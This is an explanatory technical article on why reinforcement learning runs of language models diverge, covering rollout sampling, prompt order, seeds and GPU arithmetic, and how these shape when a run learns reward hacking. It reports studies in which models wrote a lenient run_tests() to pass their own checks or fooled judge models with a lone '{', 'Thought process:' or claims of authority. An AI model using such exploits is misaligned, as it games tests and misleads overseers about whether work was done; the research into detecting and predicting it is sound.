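# Sources of randomness that make reinforcement learning runs diverge

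## Where chance enters a training run

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model produces an answer, a program scores it, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pre-training on text, often for mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer.

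Two training runs with the same starting model, data and settings can, by chance, produce models that behave differently. The difference matters most when the scoring has a flaw. For example, if a coding task rewards programs that pass a set of tests but lets the model tamper with those tests, one run may produce a model that tampers and the other a model that writes working code.

The *recipe* of a run is everything somebody chose on purpose: the starting model, prompts, reward, algorithm and settings. A *run* is one execution of a recipe from start to finish. A *rollout* is one response sampled from the model during training, or one whole episode if the model acts over several turns. An *exploit* is a behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the reward or the environment without doing the intended task, and *reward hacking* means learning an exploit.

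Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, measured how much runs of the same recipe differ. They trained two small Qwen3 language models on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the model's code but did not show the function, so the model could write a lenient run_tests() and collect full reward. *Onset* is the training step at which the share of sampled rollouts that exploit the loophole passes a set threshold, here one half. They ran the larger model ten times on each of eight recipes, repeatedly split each set of ten runs at random into two groups of five, and compared the groups' median onsets. The medians differed by 23.5% on average. For one recipe, which had a lower learning rate, the medians were identical, probably because few or none of its runs reached the threshold, and runs that never reach it are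 counted as reaching it at the last step. Without that recipe, the average difference is about 27%. Each recipe specified its own prompt order, so that order should not explain the spread, which Deng and colleagues attribute to chance in the rollouts and the environment.

Onset normally comes after *discovery*, the first time a run samples an exploit and receives reward for it. A run can discover an exploit early and take a long time to reach the halfway mark, or never reach it.

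### One training step

Many of these runs use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a second model, typically of similar size, to predict the reward. Instead of training this second model, GRPO samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares their rewards.

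Chance can enter a run before the first training step, when weights added to the model are initialized. Many runs freeze the original model and train only a small set of added weights, often through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which attaches pairs of small matrices to the model's layers and starts one matrix in each pair at random values. Deng and colleagues trained this way. A run that updates only the original weights doesn't have this source of randomness.

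On a coding task, each step then goes as follows.

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts from a shuffled list of problems: 16 per step for Deng and colleagues, 32 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes in *DeepSeek-R1*. The shuffle determines which problems come early and which share a batch. Prompt order enters here.
2. The generating software, often a separate program built for speed, samples a group of rollouts for each prompt. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. With 16 rollouts per prompt, Deng and colleagues collected 256 per step. Rollout sampling enters here. So does GPU arithmetic, because rounding errors in the probabilities can change with the load on the hardware.
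3. A program scores every rollout. In *SimHack*, code that compiled earned 0.5, and code that passed either the real tests or the loophole check earned another 3. An exploit could therefore earn as much as a correct solution.
4. The trainer turns each group's rewards into advantages. The *advantage* of a rollout is how much better it scored than the others in its group, and it sets how strongly the update reinforces that rollout.
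5. The trainer updates the weights. Tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in rollouts with a negative one less likely, while a clipping rule limits how far the update can push. GPU arithmetic enters a second time. Some recipes add a further random draw: DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 rollouts at once and split them at random into 16 batches.
6. The trainer sends the new weights to the generating software. In synchronous training, generation waits for them. In asynchronous training it carries on, and rollouts from older weights end up in later updates. Stale rollouts enter here. *DORA* (2026), which describes one such system, allows a batch to mix rollouts from several versions of the model, up to a limit on *staleness*, the number of updates between the model that produced a rollout and the model in training.

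Each training step samples from the model that the previous step updated, so a difference between two runs also changes the data each one trains on next.

### The advantage, worked through

For each rollout in a group, GRPO computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In a group of eight rollouts where one earns 1 and seven earn 0, the mean reward is 0.125. The squared deviations add up to 0.875. Dividing by seven (one less than the number of rollouts, as in the sample standard deviation) gives a variance of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.354. Dividing each rollout's deviation by the standard deviation gives 0.875 / 0.354, or about 2.5, for the rewarded rollout and about −0.35 for each of the others.

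If six of the eight earn 1, the mean rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation to about 0.46. Each rewarded rollout gets only about 0.54, and each of the two failures gets about −1.62.

The exact values depend on the implementation. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) uses the population variance, which divides by eight rather than seven. *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, because that would weight tasks differently according to their difficulty.

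| Divisor | Advantage if one of eight earns reward | Advantage of each if six of eight do |
|---|---|---|
| Sample standard deviation | 2.47 | 0.54 |
| Population standard deviation | 2.65 | 0.58 |
| None | 0.875 | 0.25 |

A lone success gets a larger advantage under every version, 4.6 times as large with division by either standard deviation and 3.5 times as large without it. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 3.5 and 0.5, as in *SimHack*, give the same advantages as 1 and 0.

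A group in which every rollout earns the same reward has no spread, so all its advantages are zero. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, such a group contributes nothing to the gradient, the direction of the update, however many of its rollouts were wrong. (Some recipes also penalise drift from a reference model, and that term still acts.)

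A single random draw can therefore have a large effect. On a problem too hard for the model, it learns nothing from a group of eight honest failures. If one of the eight rollouts is instead a rewarded exploit, that rollout gets an advantage of about 2.5, and the update pushes the model towards the exploit. On an easier problem, where five of the other seven rollouts succeed honestly, the same exploit gets an advantage of about 0.54. How often a rewarded exploit is drawn depends on the run's *exposure*, which is the probability that a rollout contains the exploit multiplied by the probability that the exploit earns reward.

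### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

Computers usually get random numbers from a random number generator, a procedure that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence. Three of the five sources of randomness use such sequences: the starting values of new weights, the order of the prompts and the sampling of rollouts.

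GPU arithmetic can make rollouts differ even when the random seed is fixed. Computers round as they add, so a sum can change slightly when the hardware adds the same numbers in a different order, and that order can depend on what else the GPU is processing. If the rounding slightly changes a token's probability, the same random number can select a different token.

According to vLLM's *Reproducibility* documentation, vLLM, a widely used program for generating text, seeds its random number generators by default but does not guarantee repeatable results, for the sake of speed. When vLLM runs as a server, repeatable results require batch-invariant kernels, small GPU programs that give the same result for an input regardless of what else they process alongside it. Even then, vLLM guarantees the same results only on the same hardware and with the same version of vLLM.

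A seed also doesn't control arrival times in asynchronous training, since it doesn't determine how long a rollout takes on a busy machine. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a mild case, in which the system trains on rollouts in the order they finish, but every rollout in a batch comes from the same weights, and the order affects the update only through rounding. In a system like *DORA*'s, timing can also affect which versions of the model generated the batch. Training agents adds environments that have their own timing. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), which trains language models on simulated shopping and household tasks, sets environment seeds but does not claim that its distributed kernels or asynchronous environments are exactly repeatable.

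The effect of unseeded randomness varies greatly between systems. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) uses PPO to choose investment portfolios, with no language model involved. Its trainer seeds every random source, and two processes with the same seed start from bit-identical weights. Repeated runs with one seed on one device still ranged from −5.1% to +33.5% on the validation objective, a spread 72% as wide as the one across a hundred seeds. Fixing the order of the GPU's arithmetic made runs repeatable but slower. Financial returns are noisy, though, and a language model may be much less sensitive to such small numerical differences.

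*LODESTAR* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to improve a language model's question answering, found a far smaller effect. A second run on the same training file scored 0.5333, against the original's 0.5343, while changing the seed of the training file produced a standard deviation of 0.0054 in scores. The run was repeated only once, and the score is an average over five datasets, which could easily hide a change in some rare behaviour.

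### Why one "seed" moves several sources

In the *LODESTAR* "same-seed" repeat, the seed fixed only the grouping and order of the questions. Rollout sampling, the arithmetic, and the placement of the programs that computed the rewards still varied between the two runs.

In some libraries, one seed controls several sources of randomness. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a main setting, seed, which defaults to 42. A second setting, data_seed, controls the order of the data, but the library uses the main seed for this unless the user sets data_seed separately. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, built on the same library, keeps these defaults and shuffles the prompts. Changing the seed from 42 to 43 therefore changes the prompt order, and also the rollouts when the trainer does its own sampling. It may also change the initial weights, but not if the user's script creates them before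 the trainer sets the seed. The documentation recommends a dedicated function for models with randomly initialised parts.

Research code groups these sources under seeds in still other ways. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) used seed 42 for both prompt shuffling and rollout sampling in its GRPO runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), one seed sets both the starting values of the LoRA weights and the order of the data. vLLM has its own seed, which defaults to 0, and the code connecting it to the training script determines whether the script's seed is passed to it. A spread reported "over three seeds" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the seed controlled.

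When parts of a program share one random number generator, they draw from a single fixed sequence of numbers. If one part uses more numbers than before, every later draw shifts, including draws the researcher meant to keep the same. According to vLLM's documentation, the setting that makes its scheduling repeatable also changes the random state of the user's code. Interruptions can cause similar problems, so *Decoupling Perception from Description* restored the saved states of its random number generators when it resumed a run. To vary one source of randomness alone, a researcher needs a separate *random stream* for it, a random number generator with its own seed that nothing else uses.

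### Two meanings of "diverge"

Two runs diverge when they start to differ from each other, as when one learns an exploit and the other does not. Engineers also say that a single run diverges when its training breaks down and its performance collapses. Only the first kind of divergence bears directly on why one run finds an exploit that an otherwise identical run misses, but a collapse is also relevant when one of the five sources of randomness causes it.

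Runs can diverge in the engineers' sense, by collapsing, without diverging from one another. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) trained with rollouts 32 updates old and repeated each setting with three seeds, which changed both the data order and the rollout samples. At every learning rate high enough to cause a collapse, all three runs collapsed in the same batch of rollouts, and until then their mean rewards per batch agreed to within 0.02. Mean reward is a coarse measure of how close runs are, however, because two runs can match on it while one earns some of its reward through an exploit.

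## Rollout sampling

A language model samples each token at random, so a single draw can determine whether a rollout contains an exploit. Suppose a model has finished its solution to a coding problem and has a 99.9% chance of ending its answer there and a 0.1% chance of going on to define run_tests(). In one run, the model ends its answer. In another run with the same weights and prompt, it defines run_tests() with a lenient test, and the rollout earns full reward. After the next update, the two runs have different weights.

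An exploit usually has many such routes. Its *propensity*, the probability that one rollout contains it, is the sum of the probabilities of every text that would count as the exploit, and each text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Many routes involve no plan to cheat. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b on examples of exploits and examined saved copies of the model (checkpoints). At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of 56 exploits followed reasoning without any word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, the share had dropped to 16.7%. The early exploits looked accidental, and although this was training on examples rather than reinforcement learning, a model may well stumble on exploits in the same way during reinforcement learning.

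GRPO can directly reinforce only text that the model samples, because only a sampled rollout has an advantage. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows that in a simplified model of GRPO that treats each behaviour as a separate option, a behaviour that starts with probability zero stays at zero. Real models give almost any text some probability, as *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) points out, but many texts are too unlikely to appear in any realistic number of samples.

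Training can indirectly make an exploit more likely even if the model hasn't sampled it, because the same weights produce all of the model's behaviour. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect rewarded a small model for using the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest. The share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" by 12, although neither word was rewarded.

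### The chance of sampling an exploit

If one rollout contains the exploit with probability p, it lacks the exploit with probability 1 − p. N independent rollouts all lack it with probability (1 − p)^N, so

chance of at least one exploit in N rollouts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the expected number of exploits is N × p.

Qwen3-4B exploited a run_tests() loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers before any training on it. At that rate, a step with 256 rollouts contains about 0.23 exploits on average (256 × 0.0009) and has about a 21% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9991^256). If the model used an exploit in only one in a million answers, 200 such steps would produce 51,200 rollouts, and about 5% of runs would ever sample the exploit.

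| Propensity | Expected exploits per step | Chance per step | Chance within 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.23 | 21% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.026 | 2.5% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0026 | 0.26% | 40% |
| 1 in a million | 0.00026 | 0.026% | 5% |

At a propensity of 0.09%, about half of runs sample the exploit by step 3 and 99% by step 20, so luck only affects how soon a run first samples it. Luck affects whether a run of this length ever samples the exploit mainly when the propensity is between about 1 in 17,000 and 1 in a million, where the chance falls from 95% to 5%. The chance of discovery, which also requires a reward, is calculated with exposure in place of p.

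p also changes during training, which the discussion so far ignores. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B against a language-model judge to which they had added a known bias, such as a bonus for praising one's own answer. They defined onset as the point where the biased reward had diverged from the clean one and the favoured behaviour was common among high-scoring answers. Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. It came sooner for behaviours that already tended to accompany good answers early in training, perhaps because learning the task made those behaviours more frequent too. In two of eight settings the model never exploited the bias, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the favoured behaviour being rare. They give one onset per setting, so another run might have found the exploit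 in those two settings. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* similarly reports that in many variations of reinforcement learning, models learned to exploit very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

The formula also assumes that p is the same for every prompt. Suppose instead that p is 9% for 1% of prompts and zero for the rest. The average is still 0.09% and the expected number of exploits per step is still 0.23. But with 16 randomly drawn prompts and 16 rollouts for each, the chance of at least one exploit in a step drops from 21% to about 12%, because the exploits are concentrated in the steps that include a susceptible prompt.

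### Which exploit a run learns first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether exposure predicts which of several exploits a run will learn. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems. A second language model judged each answer against the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. Some judges accept a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a mere claim that the answer is right. Lyu and colleagues measured how often each of seven judges accepted 14 such patterns across 471 problems.

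On its own, the model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, or less than 0.03 per step of 256 rollouts. In one run from this model, 5 of 76,800 rollouts contained a pattern and no exploit took hold, so a few occurrences may not be enough. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some with exploits so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three starting models, then measured how often each pattern appeared in 4,000 samples per starting model and set of problems.

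Of the 36 main runs, 33 had planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 32 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt. Lyu and colleagues tested the model on 200 answers every ten steps. They defined onset as the first of two consecutive tests in which the share of wrong but accepted answers with one pattern was at least five percentage points higher than at the start.

In all twelve runs that reached onset, the first exploited pattern was the one with the highest exposure, the product of propensity and the judge's acceptance rate. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in six of these runs, and the pattern with the highest propensity in two. In five runs, the first exploited pattern ranked highest on neither factor. Exposure has a smaller advantage over acceptance rate in predicting which patterns a run exploits at all. An exploited pattern outranked an unexploited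 one 97.4% of the time by exposure and 93.7% of the time by acceptance rate.

In the main runs, no pattern that started with fewer than 1.92 expected rewarded exploits per step reached onset. Lyu and colleagues set this cut-off using runs with four of the judges, and it correctly classified eight of nine runs with the other three. They also repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted the new winner in three of the four, while acceptance rate predicted it in none.

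Problem difficulty mattered as much as exposure. Lyu and colleagues split the problems into a hard set, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts, and an easy set, which it solved five to seven times. The model learned exploits only on the hard set, and did so in 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems. Some patterns on the easy set did not become more common even with more than nine expected rewarded exploits per step. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones, so a rewarded rollout had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The two sets also had different mixes of sources, which could account for part of the gap.

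Planting 14 patterns at once had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher acceptance rate. Before training, they recorded which pattern they predicted would win and the window in which they expected its onset.

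| Judge and seed | Planted patterns, with expected rewarded exploits per step | Predicted onset (window) | First onset | Later onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 0 | claim of authority 3.33, empty explanation 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | authority, 60 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1 | claim of authority 3.37, empty explanation 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | authority, 50 | explanation, 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 0 | "{" 4.33, "Thought process:" 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | "{", 40 | "Thought process:", 50 |
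| Qwen2.5-7B, 1 | "{" 4.55, "Thought process:" 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | "{", 40 | "Thought process:", 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 0 | empty explanation 3.23, fake system notice 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | explanation, 60 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1 | empty explanation 3.66, fake system notice 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | explanation, 50 | none |

Exposure named the first exploit in all six runs, and every onset fell inside its window, though always earlier than the central prediction.

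In three of these runs, the second pattern overtook the first and had replaced it by step 300. At the start, a group's average reward is low, and whichever pattern collects rewards fastest pulls ahead. Once that pattern fills most of each group, the average rises to its acceptance rate. Another pattern can then overtake it only if the judge accepts the new one more often, which gives it a positive advantage, and if the model still samples it. In the first two rows of the table, the empty explanation overtook the claim of authority with seed 1 but not with seed 0. The explanation started with higher exposure in the seed 0 run, but it had dropped out of the model's answers and never came back.

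A "seed" in these experiments changes the starting model as well as the rollout sampling, so that contrast may not be due to rollout sampling alone. In the main runs, each seed has its own planting doses and its own fine-tuned checkpoint, and in the two-pattern runs, every run has its own checkpoint. No two runs differ only in rollout sampling.

Sampling luck should also matter little in these experiments. The winning patterns in the main runs had been rewarded 234 to 804 times before onset, and at a steady rate, random counts of that size vary by only about 4% to 7%. The effect of early luck can grow, since each rewarded exploit makes the next one more likely, but sampling won't miss a pattern that earns two or more rewards per step from the start.

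### The planted words

Prime Intellect studied rarer behaviours with a simpler method. It trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 steps with a batch size of 128 and rewarded it for using one word that the prompt never mentioned. To compare rates, it prompted the model for a story about an ancient forest and ran a separate experiment for each word. Onset is the point at which half of the stories contain the word.

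| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows an exploit down but never rules it out, which goes further than the data. The rarest word turned up in about one in 640 stories, or about once every five steps at 128 rollouts per step. An exploit a thousand times rarer would probably not appear in a 100-step run.

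Each row is based on little data. Prime Intellect gives one number per word and no count of runs. All six starting rates are exact multiples of 1/640 (1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535 stories), which suggests that the three rarest words appeared in only one, two and three of 640 stories. One story in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%, and three stories with 0.1% to 1.4%, so even the order of those three words is uncertain.

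In a second set of experiments relevant to the hard-prompt condition, Prime Intellect rewarded the model for using the word "silver" and for a visible task, which was to follow a list of writing rules. The experiments varied how the rules were scored. When the model had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never managed, "silver" reached 50% at step 38. It took 47 or 51 steps when the task was so easy that the model had full marks from the start, and 58 or 77 when the model could gradually improve at the task.

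A very easy task sped up the exploit in Prime Intellect's experiment, while Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation on easy problems. The rewards worked differently. Prime Intellect added the reward for the word to the reward for the task, so even a perfect answer scored higher with "silver" in it. In Lyu and colleagues' setup, an exploit could earn no more than a correct answer, and on easy problems most rollouts in the group already earned that much.

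### Two timing laws

Lyu and colleagues found that the step of onset falls roughly as one over exposure. Their fit, for onset step t and expected rewarded exploits per step x, is

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x

or t ≈ 281 / x^1.03. Halving the exposure about doubles the wait. This is what one would expect if a run needs a roughly fixed number of rewarded exploits. Prime Intellect instead describes a logarithmic law for starting rates above 1%, in which each doubling of the rate saves three to five steps. From "forgotten" to "midnight", each halving of the rate costs three extra steps.

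The two laws follow from different assumptions about how a rare behaviour grows. If each step multiplies its probability by a constant factor, growth is exponential and the time to reach 50% depends on the logarithm of the starting rate. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives this kind of growth for an idealised version of GRPO. In Rad and colleagues' model, which uses ordinary gradient steps, a behaviour with a small probability p grows more slowly, in proportion to p². One factor of p arises because the model samples the behaviour with probability p, and the other because a given change in a rare option's score changes its probability in proportion to p. Solving dp/dt = c·p² for a small starting value p₀ gives a time to reach 50% of about 1/(c·p₀), which is the one-over-exposure law.

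In an intermediate case, only the exploit earns reward. The standard deviation of the rewards then shrinks with the exploit's probability p, so dividing by it enlarges the advantage. The probability then grows at a rate proportional to p^1.5, and the time the exploit takes to become common is proportional to 1/√p₀, where p₀ is its initial probability.

| Growth of a rare exploit | Time to onset | Effect of halving the starting rate |
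|---|---|---|
| in proportion to p² | about 1/p₀ | doubles the time |
| in proportion to p^1.5 | about 1/√p₀ | multiplies it by 1.4 |
| in proportion to p | about log(1/p₀) | adds a fixed number of steps |

Lyu and colleagues' experiments fit the first row. Their judges already accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems, so a rare exploit barely affected the standard deviation. Lyu and colleagues also found that a logarithmic growth time tracked onset somewhat less well than exposure did (a rank correlation of 0.73, against −0.84 for exposure). But this comparison covers only 14 onsets, from runs with three starting models.

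Both laws could hold in different ranges, with slow growth while an exploit is rare and closer to exponential growth once most batches contain it. Prime Intellect's results give some support for this. "Tuesday" had half the measured rate of "copper" and took more than 55 extra steps, where the logarithmic law predicts three to five. Prime Intellect attributes the delay at low rates to an early search phase, but at the measured rates the first sighting would take only about five steps on average for "Tuesday" and two and a half for "copper". Either growth after the first sighting was slow, or the measured rate for "Tuesday", which is based on a single sighting, was too high. At a true rate of 0.02%, the first sighting alone would take 39 steps on average.

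The constants don't carry over between recipes. Lyu and colleagues' fit predicts an onset for "Tuesday" at around step 1,500, but the word had nearly reached 50% by step 100. Prime Intellect used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher than theirs, so each rewarded story could change the model much more. Repeating the runs for each word and measuring the rates over many thousands of stories would settle most of this.

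### Temperature, group size and total rollouts

Sampler settings can change how likely a model is to use an exploit, even before training has changed any weights. *Temperature* sharpens or flattens the token probabilities. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. *Top-p* sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Lyu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 without discarding any tokens, while Deng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95.

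Temperature and top-p affect some exploits far more than others. For example, two exploits might each have a propensity of about 0.1% at temperature 1. The first depends on a single token with probability 0.1%, and one alternative token has the other 99.9%. At temperature 0.7 the exploit's token becomes about 19 times rarer, and a top-p of 0.95 removes it altogether, so the exploit can't appear in any rollout until training changes the probabilities. The second exploit needs five choices in a row that each have probability 25%. At temperature 0.7 each drops to about 17%, top-p removes none of them, and the propensity falls only to about 0.015%. A propensity is therefore informative about a run only if it was measured with that run's sampling settings.

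With a fixed number of prompts per step, larger groups mean more rollouts and so more chances to sample the exploit. Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per prompt can bring onset forward. With a fixed total number of rollouts, larger groups increase the advantage of a rollout that is the only one in its group to earn reward. In a group of n, that advantage is (n − 1)/√n, which is about 2.5 for a group of 8, 3.75 for 16 and 7.9 for 64.

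A group can also update the model without containing the exploit, and such an update tends to work against it. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens. They were concerned with rare correct solutions, but the arithmetic is the same for a rare exploit. Let μ be the probability that a rollout earns reward and τ the part of it that comes from the exploit. In a group of n rollouts, the chance of mixed rewards without a rewarded exploit is

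(1 − τ)^n − (μ − τ)^n − (1 − μ)^n

The first term is the chance that no rollout is a rewarded exploit. The other two remove the groups in which every rollout succeeds honestly or every rollout fails, since those produce no update. With μ = 20% and τ = 1%, the result is 30% for groups of 2, 75% for 8, 82% for 16, 72% for 32 and 28% for 128. Small groups often produce no update, and large ones usually contain the exploit. At sizes in between, the model keeps reinforcing the honest solutions it samples, which in Plyusov and colleagues' simulations lowered the probability of the ones it didn't. Common group sizes such as 8 and 16 could therefore make an exploit rarer before a run finds it.

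The total number of rollouts limits how rare a behavior can be and still be likely to appear in a run. For a 95% chance that a behavior appears at least once, a run needs about 3/p rollouts, where p is the behavior's probability per rollout. That is about 3,300 rollouts if p is 0.09% and three million if p is one in a million.

### Estimating a rare propensity before training

The obvious method is to sample the starting model and count exploits. This works when exploits are fairly common, but a count of zero proves little. If n samples contain no exploit, the propensity is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For Lyu and colleagues' 4,000 samples, the bound is 0.075%, or 0.19 exploits per step, which still allows 57 exploits over 300 steps. Showing that a run of 51,200 rollouts has at most a 5% chance of sampling an exploit would take about three million exploit-free samples, nearly sixty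 times as many as the run itself. Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 samples for each of 992 problems, around a million in all, and still found that the initial rate did not determine onset by itself.

*Importance sampling* needs fewer samples. It draws text from a second model, the proposal, which produces the exploit more often, and gives each exploit a weight to correct for this:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the proposal

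The average weight, counting samples without an exploit as zero, estimates the original propensity. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the general problem and used importance sampling to search for inputs that lead small models to a rare output. Importance sampling outperformed both plain sampling and a method that extrapolated from the model's internal scores.

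EleutherAI applied the idea to exploits in coding problems. It trained a copy of the model to give exploitative solutions without reasoning, had the copy write reasoning, and then had the original model continue from the opening words of that reasoning. At the first checkpoint, the exploit rate estimated this way was 3 in a billion. Plain sampling put it at about 3 in 10,000, though that figure rests on only a few exploits. A run of 51,200 rollouts would almost certainly contain no exploits at the first rate and about 15 at the second. Early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude, and they became accurate only once exploits were common enough to count directly.

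The estimates failed because the copy used as the proposal produced reasoning about exploiting the problem, while most early exploits followed innocent reasoning. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that, in general, when a proposal rarely produces the routes the original model would take to a rare output, a few samples get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unstable or collapses. The paper's remedy is a proposal that makes every route to the rare output more likely by a similar factor.

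The trend in EleutherAI's estimates was more useful than their level. From the first few checkpoints, the trend perfectly separated the 6 cases in which a type of exploit later exceeded a rate of 10% from the 10 in which it did not. But 8 of those 10 came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the test was much easier than predicting the outcome of a reinforcement learning run.

Newer methods try to avoid choosing a proposal distribution or to do without direct estimates. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but repeatedly shift sampling effort towards partial answers whose internal signals suggest that the rare output is near. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also describes forecasts based on extreme value theory, which extrapolate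 from the riskiest prompts in a small test set to the far larger number of prompts a model will receive in use. This work has mostly dealt with harmful outputs of fully trained models, and it is unclear how well it applies to exploits at the start of training. All these methods also need a test that recognises the exploit, so they cannot estimate how likely a model is to produce an exploit that nobody has thought of.

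## Prompt order

Some prompts are more likely than others to lead to an exploit, so prompt order can affect when a run first samples one. Most of Deng and colleagues' runs draw on 992 programming problems. At 16 problems per step, one pass takes 62 steps, and the shuffle determines when each problem comes up.

The effect on discovery depends on how many of the problems can produce the exploit at all.

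| Problems that can produce the exploit | Average step at which the first one comes up | Chance that none comes up in the first 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5 | 68% |
| 3 | 16 | 31% |
| 10 | 6 | 2% |
| 50 | 1.7 | almost zero |

With only one or three such problems, the shuffle alone can delay discovery by dozens of steps, but with 50, some appear early in every shuffle.

The stage of training also affects how strongly an update reinforces the exploit. A rewarded exploit gets a larger advantage if the model hasn't yet learned to solve the problem honestly. Deng and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first ten steps and then gradually lowered it, so an exploit in the first step moves the weights less than one in the fifteenth.

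Exploiting the reward can become common before a run has used most of its prompts. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the share of answers containing the rewarded word "silver" rose from near zero to about half in roughly 20 steps. In Deng and colleagues' setup, 20 steps cover about a third of the problems.

A shuffle also determines which prompts share a batch. Each update averages the signal from all the prompts in the batch, and a prompt whose rollouts all fail contributes nothing. If one prompt in a batch of 16 produces a rewarded exploit, that exploit provides the whole update when the other 15 produce only failures, but about a sixteenth of it when each of them produces both honest successes and failures.

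In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) took one checkpoint of a small Qwen model that was learning three-digit addition and compared its updates on separate batches of eight rollouts. The updates had a cosine similarity of 0.308, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The differences between updates had almost no direction in common, so they should largely cancel over many batches, and larger batches should give more similar updates.

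Prompt order has a lasting effect, even though every order covers the same prompts by the end of a pass. Two steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, on batches with gradients g₁ and g₂, move the weights by about −η(g₁ + g₂) in either order. The order matters only because the second gradient depends on where the first step left the weights, and that effect is proportional to η², which is tiny when η is small. Most language-model training uses the AdamW optimiser, which carries running averages of past gradients from step to step. According to *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026), this memory makes the effect of order proportional to η itself in fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, order also changes the training data, because the model writes different rollouts after a different first step.

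### Shuffles and curricula

Shuffling the prompts at random introduces chance differences between runs of the same recipe. A *curriculum*, which is an order chosen on purpose, such as easy problems first, is part of the recipe.

A shuffle with a fixed seed can count as part of the recipe or as a source of randomness. Deng and colleagues make the shuffle seed part of the recipe. They trained with verl, an open-source reinforcement learning framework. According to verl's *Config Explanation*, the order differs on every run unless the user sets the shuffle seed. A single line in a configuration file can therefore determine whether repeated runs include variation from the shuffle.

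### The SimHack simulator

Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs of 33 recipes, totaling more than 19.3 million rollouts and about 9,000 GPU-hours. They used two models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, and varied the prompt order, the number of rollouts per prompt and the learning rate, among other settings. In 305 of the runs, the loophole was that the model could write its own run_tests() function. For these runs, they also counted failed attempts and working solutions that came with a harmful run_tests() as exploits.

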